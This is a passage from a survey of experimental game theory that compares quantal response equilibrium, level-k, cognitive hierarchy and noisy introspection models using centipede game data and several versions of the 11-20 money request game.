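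A game counts as a centipede game if each player gains by passing now and taking at their next turn, but loses by passing if the opponent takes in between. The players' combined payoff can shrink as the game continues. For example, player 1 might be able to take 50 and leave 50, player 2 could then take 55 and leave 20, and player 1 could then take 52 and leave 10. Someone who wants the largest total takes immediately in this game but always passes in the 1992 game. Of the 16 games, the total grew in eight, stayed constant in two, shrank in two, and both rose and fell in four.

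At the University of the Basque Country, 151 people each played all 16 games in a fixed role. In each game, they chose to take at their first, second or third chance, or to pass every time. They saw no results until the end, when the computer picked three games for payment. The table shows what player 1s chose in four of the games.

| Game | First chance | Second chance | Third chance | Always pass |
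| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 1992 game | 4% | 33% | 41% | 22% |
| Growing total, little reason for player 1 to pass | 66% | 14% | 13% | 7% |
| Constant total | 22% | 59% | 12% | 7% |
| Shrinking total | 64% | 11% | 16% | 9% |

The equilibrium plan of taking at the first chance made up 28% of all choices in games with a growing total and 64% in games with a shrinking total. But most of the other models also predict early taking when the total shrinks, so the 64% is weak evidence of how many people reason as the equilibrium requires.

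Other games were more informative. In one with a growing total, QRE predicts that 78% of player 1s will take at their first chance, using the precision estimated for the people it describes best. Level 2 and level 3 players take at their second chance. Only 16% of player 1s took at the first chance, and 58% took at the second. In the game in the table's second row, so many player 1s took immediately that player 2's plan rarely mattered. QRE therefore predicts that player 2s will choose almost evenly among the four plans, while level 1 players take at the third chance. The shares of player 2s choosing each plan were 20%, 20%, 36% and 24%, which is closer to an even split than to the level 1 prediction.

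### Different models for different people

Iriberri and colleagues used a mixture model to sort people into groups. The model assumes that the population contains several types, each following one rule in all 16 games but sometimes making errors. They calculated how likely each person's 16 choices would be under each rule, then found the group sizes and error rates that made everyone's choices most likely. A rule that describes a few people very well can therefore get a small share of the population, even if another rule fits better on average.

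Iriberri and colleagues estimated the shares twice, first assuming that a person who departs from a rule picks a plan at random, then assuming that costlier departures are rarer. QRE has its own model of errors, so it is the same in both estimates. The table gives the results after they removed groups that were too small or made too many errors.

| Group | Random errors | Costlier errors rarer |
| --- | --- | --- |
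| Level 1 | 31% | 43% |
| Level 2 | 21% | 8% |
| Level 3 | 11% | 6% |
| QRE | 27% | 29% |
| Nash equilibrium | 8% | 11% |
| Optimists, who aim for their highest possible payoff | 3% | 3% |

Level-k accounts for around 60% of people in both versions and QRE for a little over a quarter. Iriberri and colleagues conclude that no single model can explain how people depart from equilibrium. To check whether level-k had an advantage from being split into three groups, they allowed two QRE groups with different precisions, which raised QRE's share only from 27% to 28%.

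The level-k groups are very noisy, however. In the version with random errors, a level 1 person follows the rule 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four plans at random, so they make the predicted choice only 55% of the time, compared with 25% for someone who always chooses at random. Both explanations rely heavily on noise, and they differ mainly in whether players' beliefs about others are accurate.

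Simple versions of altruism and dislike of inequality each described 3% of people or fewer. When Iriberri and colleagues let the strength of these preferences vary, the combined share rose to 14%, but this mostly reclassified people who had been counted as equilibrium players, a group that almost disappeared. The estimated preferences were so weak that the inequality-averse group's predictions differed from equilibrium in only two of the 32 decisions (16 games in two roles), and the altruists' in six. They acknowledge that P. J. Healy found more support for social preferences in 2017, when he asked people directly about their preferences and beliefs, but point out that he used only games with growing totals, in which altruism has the most influence.

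The 1992 explanation, in which selfish players pass because a few others are altruists, did slightly better. It described 11% of people, nearly all of whom would otherwise have been in the level-k groups. But these people would have to believe that 68% of others were altruists, far more than the 5% McKelvey and Palfrey needed.

Iriberri and colleagues also tested the models' predictions by leaving out each game in turn, fitting the models to the other 15 and predicting each person's choice in the missing one. The mixture predicted almost 48% of choices correctly, while level-k alone predicted fewer than 45%. For the group as a whole, QRE alone was not significantly better than random choice, and only the mixture beat random choice in every game. This is a harder test than fitting, but the same people made all the choices, so it does not show that the shares would be similar elsewhere.

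### Three ways to record a choice

Iriberri and colleagues asked people for their plans in every game because they needed to know what each person intended to do, even at moves that play might not reach. They argued that this would not distort behavior, because earlier studies had found similar results whether people chose plans or played move by move. Nagel and Tang had suspected that the two methods might produce substantially different results, and Iriberri and colleagues found some differences themselves in a separate experiment published in 2020. In three of four centipede games, play ended earlier when people moved in turn than when they chose plans.

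*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods of recording choices with the same people. In the first, players move in turn. In the second, each player chooses a reduced plan, as in the Basque experiment, stating only the turn at which they would take, if any. A player with three turns has four such plans. In the third, each player chooses a full plan, stating what they would do at every turn, even those that their own earlier choices rule out. There are eight full plans, four of which begin by taking and so lead to the same result. Nash equilibrium predicts that the game will end at the first move under all three methods.

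At Caltech and the University of California, Irvine, 192 people played six centipede games under each method. They learned no results while choosing plans. Playing in turn reveals how each game ends, so this method always came last, while the order of the other two varied. To compare the methods, Hu and colleagues took each pair that had played in turn and worked out when their game would have ended under the same two players' plans. The table shows the average final move, where 7 means that nobody took.

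| Game | In turn | Reduced plans | Full plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each pass adds 50 points to both amounts | 4.60 | 4.91 | 4.31 |
| Each pass adds 80 points to both amounts | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.49 |
| Amounts double, in a ratio of 2.5 to 1 | 5.36 | 5.39 | 5.34 |
| Amounts double, in a ratio of 4 to 1 | 4.65 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| Constant total, smaller share falls 60% per pass | 1.23 | 1.41 | 1.51 |
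| Constant total, smaller share falls 20% per pass | 1.92 | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| All six | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.86 |

Across all six games, play ended about 0.14 of a move later with reduced plans than with either of the other methods. The differences are small but statistically significant (p = 0.044 against playing in turn and p = 0.025 against full plans). The comparison with full plans is more convincing because the order of reduced and full plans varied. When people played in turn, they had more experience and had seen some results, which might have made them take earlier.

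### Why fewer plans can mean later taking

Dynamic cognitive hierarchy, which Lin and Palfrey introduced in 2024, predicts this pattern. In this version of cognitive hierarchy, players update their beliefs about the opponent's level as the game proceeds. Level-0 players choose at random, so their behavior depends on how many options the experimenter offers.

When players move in turn, a level-0 player takes with probability one-half at each turn. With full plans, the probability of taking at the first turn is also one-half, since four of the eight plans begin by taking. It falls to one-quarter with reduced plans, because only one of the four begins that way. Level-0 players therefore pass for longer with reduced plans, and higher-level players may too, because they always allow for the possibility that their opponent is at level 0.

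In the game where each pass adds 80 points, for example, player 1 can take 470 points at move 5. Passing gives player 1 450 points if player 2 then takes and 630 if player 2 passes, so passing gives player 1 more points on average if player 2 has more than an 11% chance of passing. If the average level is 1.25, as Hu and colleagues estimated from a pilot experiment, a level-2 player 1 starts out believing that player 2 is at level 0 with probability 44% and at level 1 with probability 56%. A level-1 player 2 passes at moves 2 and 4 and takes at move 6.

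| | In turn | Reduced plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that level 0 passes at moves 2 and 4 | 25% | 50% |
| Chance at move 5 that player 2 is at level 0 | 17% | 29% |
| Chance that player 2 passes at move 6 | 8% | 14% |
| Average value of passing at move 5 | 465 points | 476 points |
| Level 2's best choice | Take 470 points | Pass |

The change in method switches this player's best choice from taking to passing, but in either case the two choices differ by only about 5 points, or 10 cents at 2 cents a point. A player who responds noisily may therefore hardly change, although one who always best-responds would switch. In the experiment, the average final move in this game was almost the same under both methods.

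Hu and colleagues had used the pilot to select three games in which dynamic cognitive hierarchy predicts large effects and three in which it predicts small ones. The effects were no larger in the first group. The researchers then added logit responses to the model and re-estimated it from the pilot data. The next table compares both sets of predictions with the results. It shows the largest difference between the two methods, at any move, in the percentage of games that have ended by that move.

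| Game | Predicted without noise | Predicted with noise | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each pass adds 50 points | 12.8 | 26.5 | 9.4 |
| Each pass adds 80 points | 25.1 | 4.6 | 10.4 |
| Doubling, ratio of 2.5 to 1 | 18.8 | 15.1 | 5.2 |
| Doubling, ratio of 4 to 1 | 25.1 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Constant total, 60% fall | 7.2 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Constant total, 20% fall | 46.0 | 31.6 | 15.6 |

With noise, the model predicts large effects only in the first and last games. Compared with playing in turn, reduced plans delayed the end by an average of 0.31 of a move in these two games and 0.06 in the other four. Compared with full plans, the average delay was 0.42 of a move in the first and last games and practically zero in the others. The difference between the two groups of games is clear when reduced plans are compared with full plans (p = 0.003) but less certain when they are compared with playing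 in turn (p = 0.057). The noisy model correctly predicts which games have the larger effects but greatly overestimates their size. The pilot had only 16 participants, and Hu and colleagues made these predictions after the simpler model had failed.

### What noise contributes

Agent QRE also predicts that the method will matter, for two reasons. The methods give players different numbers of options, which affects play at very low precision because players then choose almost at random. They also differ in when players choose. Suppose player 2 would lose 100 points by passing at the last move, but play has only a 5% chance of getting there. Someone choosing a plan in advance loses an average of 5 points by including this mistake, so it will be fairly common, but someone who has reached the last move loses the full 100 points and will make the mistake much less often. Players expect this, so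 games usually end earlier when people move in turn than when they choose either kind of plan.

This might help explain the one result that clearly contradicts dynamic cognitive hierarchy without noise. In the constant-total game with the 60% fall, play ended significantly later when players submitted full plans than when they moved in turn, although the model predicts no difference. The noisy version estimated from the pilot also predicts almost no difference in that game, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

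Hu and colleagues fitted three models to the choices from all six games and all three methods.

| Model | Log-likelihood |
| --- | --- |
| Dynamic cognitive hierarchy with best responses | −4,270 |
| Agent QRE | −3,986 |
| Dynamic cognitive hierarchy with logit responses | −3,927 |

The combined model fits significantly better than the other two, but most of its improvement over dynamic cognitive hierarchy comes from noise. Adding logit noise to dynamic cognitive hierarchy raises the log-likelihood by 343, while replacing agent QRE's accurate beliefs with levels of reasoning raises it by 59. With full plans, the combined model and agent QRE fit about equally well. Agent QRE's estimated λ is 0.015 per point, or 0.75 per dollar, close to the 0.61 from the 1992 six-move games. This comparison is rough because each game in the new experiment had a one-in-six chance of being paid.

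The list of plans that people saw may also have affected the shares that Iriberri and colleagues estimated from the Basque results. As dynamic cognitive hierarchy would suggest, their level-k model fitted better when level 0 chose at random among the four reduced plans than when it tossed a coin at every move. But an average delay of 0.14 of a move is much too small to explain why most people in centipede experiments pass at the first move.

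## The 11-20 money request game, 2012 to 2014: steps of reasoning or noise?

### A game designed for level-k

Both level-k and QRE needed a lot of noise to describe play in the centipede game, and the estimated levels depended on what researchers assumed about level 0. Arad and Rubinstein designed the 11-20 game so that a single choice would reveal a player's level.

A level-k model specifies a rule for level-0 players, who don't think about their opponent, and the share of the population at each level. Every player at a higher level k acts as if the opponent were at level k − 1 and chooses the best response. In the plain version, players choose without error but are wrong about most of their opponents, whereas players in a QRE make errors but have correct beliefs about how often opponents make each choice.

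Researchers usually assume a level-0 rule and then look for the shares of players at each level that best fit the choices. Arad and Rubinstein objected that this method can assign a level of reasoning to a choice the player made for some other reason. They wanted a game in which people would naturally reason in steps and have few other ways to decide.

The obvious starting point is 20, the largest sum a player can be sure of getting and a sensible request for anyone who would rather not think about the opponent. The best response is clear from the rules, so level 1 asks for 19, level 2 for 18 and level 3 for 17. These choices don't require very precise beliefs. A level-1 player who expects completely random requests still does best with 19, which pays 21 shekels on average, while 20 and 18 each pay 20. A level-2 player asks for 18 as long as more than 52.5% of the others ask for 19, and a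 level-3 player asks for 17 if more than 55% ask for 18.

In the traveler's dilemma, any lower claim wins the bonus, so a player who is unsure of the other's claim may undercut by several steps. Undercutting also takes money from the other traveler, which some people dislike doing. In the 11-20 game, winning the bonus takes nothing from the other player. Arad and Rubinstein cite a study of the traveler's dilemma by Pablo Brañas-Garza, María Paz Espinosa and Pedro Rey-Biel, in which only 30% of players' written explanations mentioned undercutting.

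### What the students asked for

The players were economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. During class, each student received a paper form with one of three versions of the game and played it once against a random classmate, for real money. The basic version went to 108 of them.

| Request | Level | Nash equilibrium | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% |
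| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 14 | 6 | 0% | 6% |
| 13 | 7 | 0% | 3% |
| 12 | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 9 | 0% | 4% |

The shares of players who asked for 20 and 19 are close to the equilibrium, but the other shares are not. In equilibrium, half of players ask for 15 or 16, but only 7% did. Another 74% asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in equilibrium.

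Arad and Rubinstein fitted a model with levels 0 to 3 and a group who choose at random. It puts 32% of players in the random group. Of the rest, it puts 5% at level 0, 13% at level 1, 39% at level 2 and 43% at level 3. Adding levels 4 and 5 did not improve the fit significantly. The model matches the shares of the four highest requests almost perfectly, but it has four adjustable numbers, so the fit is weak evidence that people reasoned in steps.

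### What they wrote on the back

Better evidence comes from the students' explanations. After everyone had chosen, the experimenters asked them to write down their reasons, without having warned them beforehand. Almost all those who had asked for 18 or 19, and 77% of those who had asked for 17, described steps of reasoning that started from 20. One typical student asked for 18, believing that many people would expect most requests to be 20 and so ask for 19. Students who asked for 20 typically wrote that they were unlikely to win the bonus and preferred the highest certain amount.

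Students explained low requests differently. Only one described 16 as the result of four steps of reasoning, and nobody explained a request from 11 to 15 that way. Many called these low requests guesses. Six students noticed that the chain of best responses returns to 20 after reaching 11.

In a 2010 draft, Arad and Rubinstein reported unpaid online games that support this reading of low requests. When 666 people, mostly students of game theory, could ask for $91 to $100 with a bonus of $100, 18% asked for $92 to $96. When another 135 could ask for $1 to $100, only 2% did. Each of these requests is the same number of steps from $100 in both games, so if people had reached them by reasoning step by step, the two shares should have been about the same. Guesses would be spread over far more numbers in the second game, so fewer would fall between $92 and $96.

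The explanations also count against a literal reading of QRE, in which players have an accurate idea of how often others make each request. Most students built up their prediction one step at a time, and few described a best response to a belief without saying how they had arrived at it. But they wrote their explanations after choosing, were not paid for accuracy, and may have tidied up their reasons. The explanations cannot distinguish level-k from cognitive hierarchy, as Arad and Rubinstein acknowledge. Someone who asks for 18 because they expect most others to ask for 19 may also expect a few requests of 20 without mentioning them.

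Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski introduced a method for collecting players' reasons before their final choice. Players form teams of two, and each sends the other a suggestion and one message arguing for it. The computer then carries out one member's final decision, chosen at random, so players have a reason to argue clearly. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, used this method with 72 students at the University of Virginia, who played an existing variant of the 11-20 game with the numbers rearranged. Assistants read the messages and classified 31 students as level 0. Only 12 of these suggested 20, while eight suggested 19 and the rest suggested numbers from 12 to 18. The new order may have affected their choices, but the result casts some doubt on the assumption that everyone at level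 0 asks for 20.

### What each request earned

A player doesn't have to reason in steps to find 17 attractive. The next table shows what each request would have earned on average against the choices of the 108 students. For example, 30% asked for 18, so asking for 17 would have earned an average of 17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23 shekels. The last column gives the logit QRE with a precision λ of 0.5 per shekel.

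| Request | Students | Average payoff | QRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 6% | 20.0 | 10% |
| 19 | 12% | 20.2 | 18% |
| 18 | 30% | 20.4 | 24% |
| 17 | 32% | 23.0 | 25% |
| 16 | 6% | 22.4 | 17% |
| 15 | 1% | 16.2 | 5% |
| 11 to 14 | 13% | 11.0 to 14.2 | 1% |

The most common request was also the most profitable, as any theory of noisy payoff-seeking predicts. The QRE also peaks at 17 and predicts that two-thirds of requests fall between 17 and 19, without assuming that anyone starts from 20 or counts steps. (The few requests below 15 would lower an estimate of λ and move the peak to 18.) A high share of requests for 17 and 18 is therefore poor evidence for favoring steps of reasoning over noise, or the reverse.

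Requesting 16 shekels earned an average of 22.4, more than requesting 18, 19 or 20, yet only a fifth as many students chose 16 as chose 18. Any regular QRE predicts that 16 would be chosen more often than 18. The basic version alone can't settle whether regular QRE fits, because the payoffs are estimated from 108 choices. The 2-shekel advantage of 16 over 18 is only about 1.6 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation in a sample this large.

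Under level-k, 16 is rare because few people take a fourth step. Arad and Rubinstein connect this with how hard it is to follow sentences such as "A thinks that B thinks that A thinks" when they get too long. But the limit may not be fixed. In a model by Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta, people take another step only if the possible gain is worth the mental effort. Their experiment confirmed that higher incentives lead to more steps, according to *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*.

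Cognitive hierarchy can explain why a player would stop at 17 even if further reasoning were not difficult. The best response to the actual mix of requests among students who asked for 17 or more is 17, which pays 24.5 shekels, compared with 24 for 16. A player who could reason further, and who correctly judged how many players were at each lower level, would therefore also ask for 17. However, none of the explanations described this reasoning, and the advantage is only half a shekel.

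### One more way to win the bonus

Seventy-two students played the cycle version, in which a request of 20 wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. The equilibrium stays the same. Arad and Rubinstein wanted to see whether a more attractive starting point would lead people to take more steps.

| Request | Students | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 13% | 20.2 |
| 19 | 47% | 21.6 |
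| 18 | 22% | 27.4 |
| 17 | 10% | 21.4 |
| 16 | 4% | 18.0 |
| 11 to 15 | 3% | 11.2 to 15.8 |

The combined share of 17, 18 and 19 hardly changed, from 74% to 79%, but requests for 19 rose from 12% to 47%. Every student who explained a choice of 18 or 19 again described steps of reasoning, as did four of the seven who explained a choice of 17. Arad and Rubinstein concluded that the new rule had drawn attention to 20, so students expected others to choose it and took only one step.

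The new rule raised the average payoff from asking for 20 by only 0.2 shekels, because just 1% of players asked for 11. In a QRE with a λ of 0.28 per shekel, for example, about 20% of players ask for 19 in both versions.

The cycle version also provides stronger evidence against accurate beliefs than the rarity of 16 does. Asking for 19 pays 19 + 20 × (the share who ask for 20), and asking for 18 pays 18 + 20 × (the share who ask for 19). Asking for 19 therefore pays more only if the share for 19 exceeds the share for 20 by less than 5 percentage points. In a regular QRE, 19 can be more common than 18 only if this condition holds. In the experiment, the share for 19 was 34 points higher than the share for 20. Asking for 19 therefore earned almost 6 shekels less on average than asking for 18, a gap about three and a half times its standard error.

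Level-k explains these losses, because level-1 players don't expect so many others to reason as they do. But it doesn't predict the difference between the two versions, because requests should stay the same if the shares of the levels do. The model can describe both sets of results only if the share of level-1 players rises in the cycle version. The reason for that rise, that people were more likely to notice the number 20, is not part of the model.

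People similarly neglected payoffs in the unpaid game with requests from $1 to $100. The most common request was 100, at 30%, followed by 99 at 26%, 98 at 22% and 97 at 6%. Against these choices, 100 would have paid $100 on average, 99 would have paid $129, 98 $124 and 97 $119. The errors in a regular QRE would not make the worst of these four requests the most common, though people may well have been careless in other ways without real money.

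### Caution, practice and time pressure

A player who asks for 16 gives up 4 certain shekels for a chance at 20 more, so people may avoid low requests because they dislike risk. (In Arad and Rubinstein's third version, the costless-iterations version, all requests below 20 are equally costly.) *Choices in the 11–20 Game* (2018) finds that, in Nash equilibrium, risk-averse players ask for more than risk-neutral players do. With one common formula for risk aversion and a fairly high degree of it, the equilibrium shares are 8% for 20, 16% for 19, 23% for 18, 31% for 17 and 22% for 16. Except for the share for 16, these are not far from the shares in Tel Aviv.

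However, caution doesn't explain why players chose 16 so much less often than 18. If a player values money by its logarithm, doubling a small sum is worth as much to them as doubling a large one. Given the Tel Aviv choices, this player would value asking for 16 as much as a certain 20.7 shekels, and asking for 18 as much as a certain 19.7. Under the same family of formulas, a player cautious enough to prefer 18 to 16 would prefer 20 to both.

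In an experiment reported in the same article, 96 students in Shanghai played the 11-20 game and then chose between lotteries that measured their attitudes to risk. Of those who had asked for 18 or more, 89% were highly risk-averse, compared with 63% of those who had asked for less (p = 0.03). A request of 19 rather than 17 may thus come from greater caution and not from less reasoning. The students also played a beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever is closest to 0.7 times the average. Their levels in the two games were not significantly related. *Depth of reasoning in the 11-20 game* (Acikgoz et al.) finds that students with higher scores on a test of cognitive reflection tended to ask for more in a variant of the game, although a simple reading of level-k suggests they would ask for less.

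Lindner and Sutter (2013), in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11–20 money request game*, had people play repeatedly and found little learning at best. Players' depth of reasoning remained low, and their choices stayed clearly different from the equilibrium. Compte, by contrast, thinks people would plausibly learn with practice to spread their requests over a wider range, since the best response to what others choose is to request a lower number.

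Lindner and Sutter also found, surprisingly, that choices came closer to the equilibrium under time pressure. If each lower number required another step of thought, time pressure should have raised requests. They suggest that people in a hurry rely on intuition and feel less drawn to the high numbers, but they allow that the closer match may be a coincidence.

More random choice could produce the same coincidence. To turn the Tel Aviv results into the equilibrium distribution, 43% of the requests would have to change. If half the players had chosen at random and the other half as before, that share would fall below 37%, because random choices put more weight on 15 and 16. Both QRE and level-k with a random group can predict a shift towards random choice under time pressure, QRE if the pressure lowers precision and level-k if it makes the random group larger. The result is therefore evidence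 against reading each request as a count of steps, but it doesn't favor one noisy model over another.

### Half steps and quarter steps

Choo and Kaplan (2014), in *Explaining Behavior in the "11-20" Game*, tested whether people would show the same levels of reasoning when the steps between possible requests were smaller. They replicated the basic game with economics students at the University of Exeter and added two versions. In one, the steps were 0.5, and asking for 0.5 or 1 less than the other player won the bonus of 20. In the other, the steps were 0.25, and asking for 0.25 to 1 less won it. The equilibrium share of requests within each whole unit is the same in all three games. For instance, 5% of players should ask for 20 in the basic game, and 5% should ask for 20 or 19.5 in the half-step game.

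A level 1 player who best responds exactly requests 19 in the basic game, 19.5 in the half-step game and 19.75 in the quarter-step game. A level 3 player requests 17, 18.5 and 19.25. If students came from the same population and reasoned in exact steps, each level should have made up about the same share of students in every game.

Choo and Kaplan ran the basic and half-step games in 2012 and the half-step and quarter-step games in 2013. They assigned the games by seating area rather than at random. To make the groups comparable, they selected students from each group so that the numbers chosen in a later beauty contest had similar distributions across groups. This left 117 students per game in 2012 and 91 in 2013.

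The basic game gave much the same results as in Tel Aviv, but the levels were not stable across games. In 2012, 73% of students made requests matching levels 1 to 3 in the basic game, and 41% did in the half-step game. In 2013, those shares were 40% in the half-step game and 7% in the quarter-step game. A quarter of the students in the quarter-step game asked for 19, which would put them at level 4.

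Probably few of these students had taken four steps. A request of 19 wins against every request from 19.25 to 20, so it suits someone who expects others to ask for about 20 but is unsure of the exact amount. One student expected others to choose among 19.75, 19.5, 19.25 and 19, so asked for 18.75 to beat them all. Such a player reasons in steps but allows for variation in what others do, which the plain level-k model leaves out.

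Choo and Kaplan therefore let players above level 0 respond noisily, using the logit rule, and expect noise from the levels below them. They made the same change to the cognitive hierarchy model and compared both models with QRE. Level 0 always asks for 20 in the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models. The table gives the log-likelihoods, with random choice for comparison.

| Game and year | Random choice | QRE | Noisy cognitive hierarchy | Noisy level-k |
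| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, 2012 | −269.4 | −228.4 | −225.1 | −217.7 |
| Half steps, 2012 | −344.5 | −308.6 | −304.0 | −302.7 |
| Half steps, 2013 | −267.9 | −247.6 | −243.0 | −241.4 |
| Quarter steps, 2013 | −328.6 | −314.2 | −301.5 | −300.0 |

Both models with levels fit significantly better than QRE in all four sessions. In the basic game, QRE correctly predicts the peak at 18 but predicts that 13% of players will ask for 20, when only 3% did. In the quarter-step game, it predicts a low hump, with about 4% of players at each of the higher numbers, but 25% asked for 19. Those students could have raised their average earnings from 21.6 to 25.1 by asking for 18.75, but only 9% of players did so. As in the cycle version, many people stopped one step short of a more profitable request. A preference for round numbers may partly explain why they chose 19.

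The statistical test did not penalize models for having more parameters. Noisy level-k has seven, noisy cognitive hierarchy has two and QRE has one. A common correction subtracts one point from the log-likelihood for each parameter. With this correction, noisy level-k and QRE fit almost equally well in both half-step sessions, but noisy level-k still fits better in the basic and quarter-step games. Noisy cognitive hierarchy scores 2 to 4 points higher than QRE in three sessions and 12 points higher in the quarter-step game, which makes it the more convincing alternative to QRE.

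The estimated levels are less convincing than the fit. In the half-step game, noisy level-k puts 51% of students at level 2 in 2012 and 93% in 2013, although the two groups' requests did not differ significantly. Noisy cognitive hierarchy gives more consistent estimates, but its average levels, which range from 3.1 to 4.1, are higher than the 2.4 Arad and Rubinstein estimated for Tel Aviv with cognitive hierarchy, and higher than most students' explanations suggest.

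In a January 2014 draft, Choo and Kaplan disagreed with Arad and Rubinstein's use of level-k to study this game. In their April draft, *Are Behaviours in the "11-20" Game Well Explained by the level-k Model?* (Choo and Kaplan, 2014), they concluded that their findings supported it. The January draft tested and rejected Arad and Rubinstein's assumption of exact best responses, then introduced the noisy models as a modification. The April draft counts both noisy models as forms of level-k and reports consistent proportions of types across the games, whereas the January draft found that the proportions from noisy level-k differed significantly in 2012. Under either conclusion, models that combine steps of reasoning with noise fit the students' choices better than QRE does.

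A level-k model with quantal responses also predicted choices best in a broader comparison. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared five models, including QRE, noisy introspection and cognitive hierarchy, on ten sets of experimental data.

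## Rearranged 11-20 games, 2017: testing the models on new games and on beliefs

### Moving 19 away from 20

In the basic 11-20 game, people have two reasons to ask for 19. It is one step of reasoning away from 20, and it gives up only 1 shekel for a chance to win 20. In *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game* (published online on 31 December 2016), Goeree, Louis and Zhang separated these reasons by rearranging the numbers. Players saw ten boxes in a row, received the amount in the box they chose, and won the bonus if their box was immediately to the left of the other player's. The far-right box always held 20.

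| Version | Boxes from left to right | Steps from 20 to 19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 | 1 |
| Moderate | 14, 13, 12, 11, 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 20 | 5 |
| Extreme | 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 20 | 9 |

The amounts differ by at most 9 points, so a player who is certain of getting the bonus of 20 gains by moving to the next box, whatever amount it holds. A level-k model in which level 0 chooses 20 therefore predicts the same boxes in every version. Level 1 chooses the box next to 20 even if it holds only 15 or 11, and in the extreme version only a level 9 player would choose 19.

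The players were 144 students in Zurich. Half played with these amounts, and the other half played three parallel games with amounts from 1 to 10 and a bonus of 8. In both groups, the highest amount was worth 5 Swiss francs. Each student played all three versions in each of three stages. In the first stage, they faced one random opponent. In the second, they earned their average payoff against all 23 others in the session. The third stage worked the same way, but they first guessed how many of the 23 would choose each box. They saw no results until the end.

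In the basic version, students chose 17, 18 or 19 in 77% of cases, similar to the result in Tel Aviv. The next table shows how often they chose the highest amount.

| Version | Chose 20 (amounts 11 to 20) | Chose 10 (amounts 1 to 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 10% | 11% |
| Moderate | 18% | 36% |
| Extreme | 27% | 46% |

These shares rose steeply across the versions, although they should be the same in every version if level 0 players always take the highest amount. In the extreme version, choices clustered at the two ends of the row, on 19 and 20. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Virginia, where 47 of 72 students (65%) suggested one of these two numbers, and the distribution did not differ significantly from the one in Zurich. Counting steps from 20 would put everyone who chose 19 at level 9, but none of the messages that the Virginia students wrote to their teammates showed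 more than two steps of reasoning.

Nash equilibrium doesn't explain choices of 19 any better. Choosing 11 in the extreme version gives up 9 points, so it is as good as 20 only if the other player chooses 20 with probability 9/20. Choosing 12 gives up 8 points, so it is as good as 20 only if the other player chooses 11 with probability 8/20. In the symmetric equilibrium, players therefore choose 20 with probability 45%, 11 with 40% and 12 with the remaining 15%. Nobody chooses 19, because a player can win the bonus with 19 only if the other player chooses 18, and nobody does.

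### Noise that players expect

Goeree and colleagues explained the popularity of 19 with noisy introspection, in which people reason in steps, make errors at each step, and expect others to make errors too. The model comes from Goeree and Holt (2004), in *A model of noisy introspection*. It is built from the logit rule, with φ_μ(q) standing for the choice probabilities of a player who believes that the other will behave as the distribution q describes. The noise level μ is the inverse of the precision λ. The player's belief about the other's choice is itself a noisy response to a belief about the player's choice, and so on:

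φ = lim φ_μ0(φ_μ1(φ_μ2( … φ_μn(q) … ))), with μ0 ≤ μ1 ≤ μ2 ≤ … and the noise growing without limit.

The first noise level, μ0, applies to the player's own choice, μ1 to what the player thinks the other will do, and μ2 to what the player thinks the other expects. The noise increases with each step because thinking further ahead is harder, as in chess. Very distant steps are practically random, so the starting belief q makes no difference and the model always gives a single prediction, even in games with several Nash equilibria. According to Emirahmetoğlu's *A Horse Race among Models of Strategic Thinking across Similar Games* (2015), the noise in the 2004 version grows by a constant factor at each step.

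Goeree and colleagues adapted the model so that people could differ. A level k player has the same noise level μ for k steps and infinite noise after that. This gives a simple sequence:

- φ_0 makes every option equally likely.
- φ_k = φ_μ(φ_(k−1)), so each level responds noisily to the noisy choices of the level below.

*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) uses the same construction under the name level-k quantal response. Choo and Kaplan's noisy level-k model is very similar, except that its level 0 players always ask for 20.

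Other models are special cases or limits of this one. As μ falls to zero, each level best-responds exactly, which gives the level-k model with a random level 0. If μ stays fixed and the number of steps grows without limit, the responses may converge to a distribution that satisfies φ = φ_μ(φ), which is a QRE. If they converge when μ is zero, the result is a Nash equilibrium, but this can't happen in the basic 11-20 game because its best responses cycle.

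Goeree and colleagues call the main feature of the model "common knowledge of noise". Researchers who fit level-k models usually add errors to people's choices but assume that each level expects the level below to choose without error. In the moderate version, a level 1 player who expects completely random choices does best by choosing 19, which earns 21 points on average. A level 2 player who is sure that the other will choose 19 chooses the 11 to the left of 19, expecting 31 points. In noisy introspection, a level 2 player expects only about a third of level 1 players to choose 19. Choosing 11 then earns 17.7 points on average and 19 earns 22.9, so 19 is still the better choice.

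The researchers used choices in the basic version to estimate a noise level of 1.862 and an average level of about 1.4, with levels following a Poisson distribution. The table shows what these estimates imply.

| Level | Share of players | Most common choice, basic version | Most common choice, extreme version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | None, all equally likely | None, all equally likely |
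| 1 | 35% | 19 (34%) | 19 (34%) |
| 2 | 24% | 18 (61%) | 19 (62%) |
| 3 | 11% | 17 (95%) | 19 (57%) |
| 4 and above | 5% | 16 or lower | 19 (about half) |

In the basic version, each level undercuts the one below, as in an ordinary level-k model. In the extreme version, 19 is the leftmost box, and the boxes near 20 hold too little to be worth choosing unless very many players choose 20. Every level above 0 therefore chooses 19 most often.

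### The QRE of the basic game

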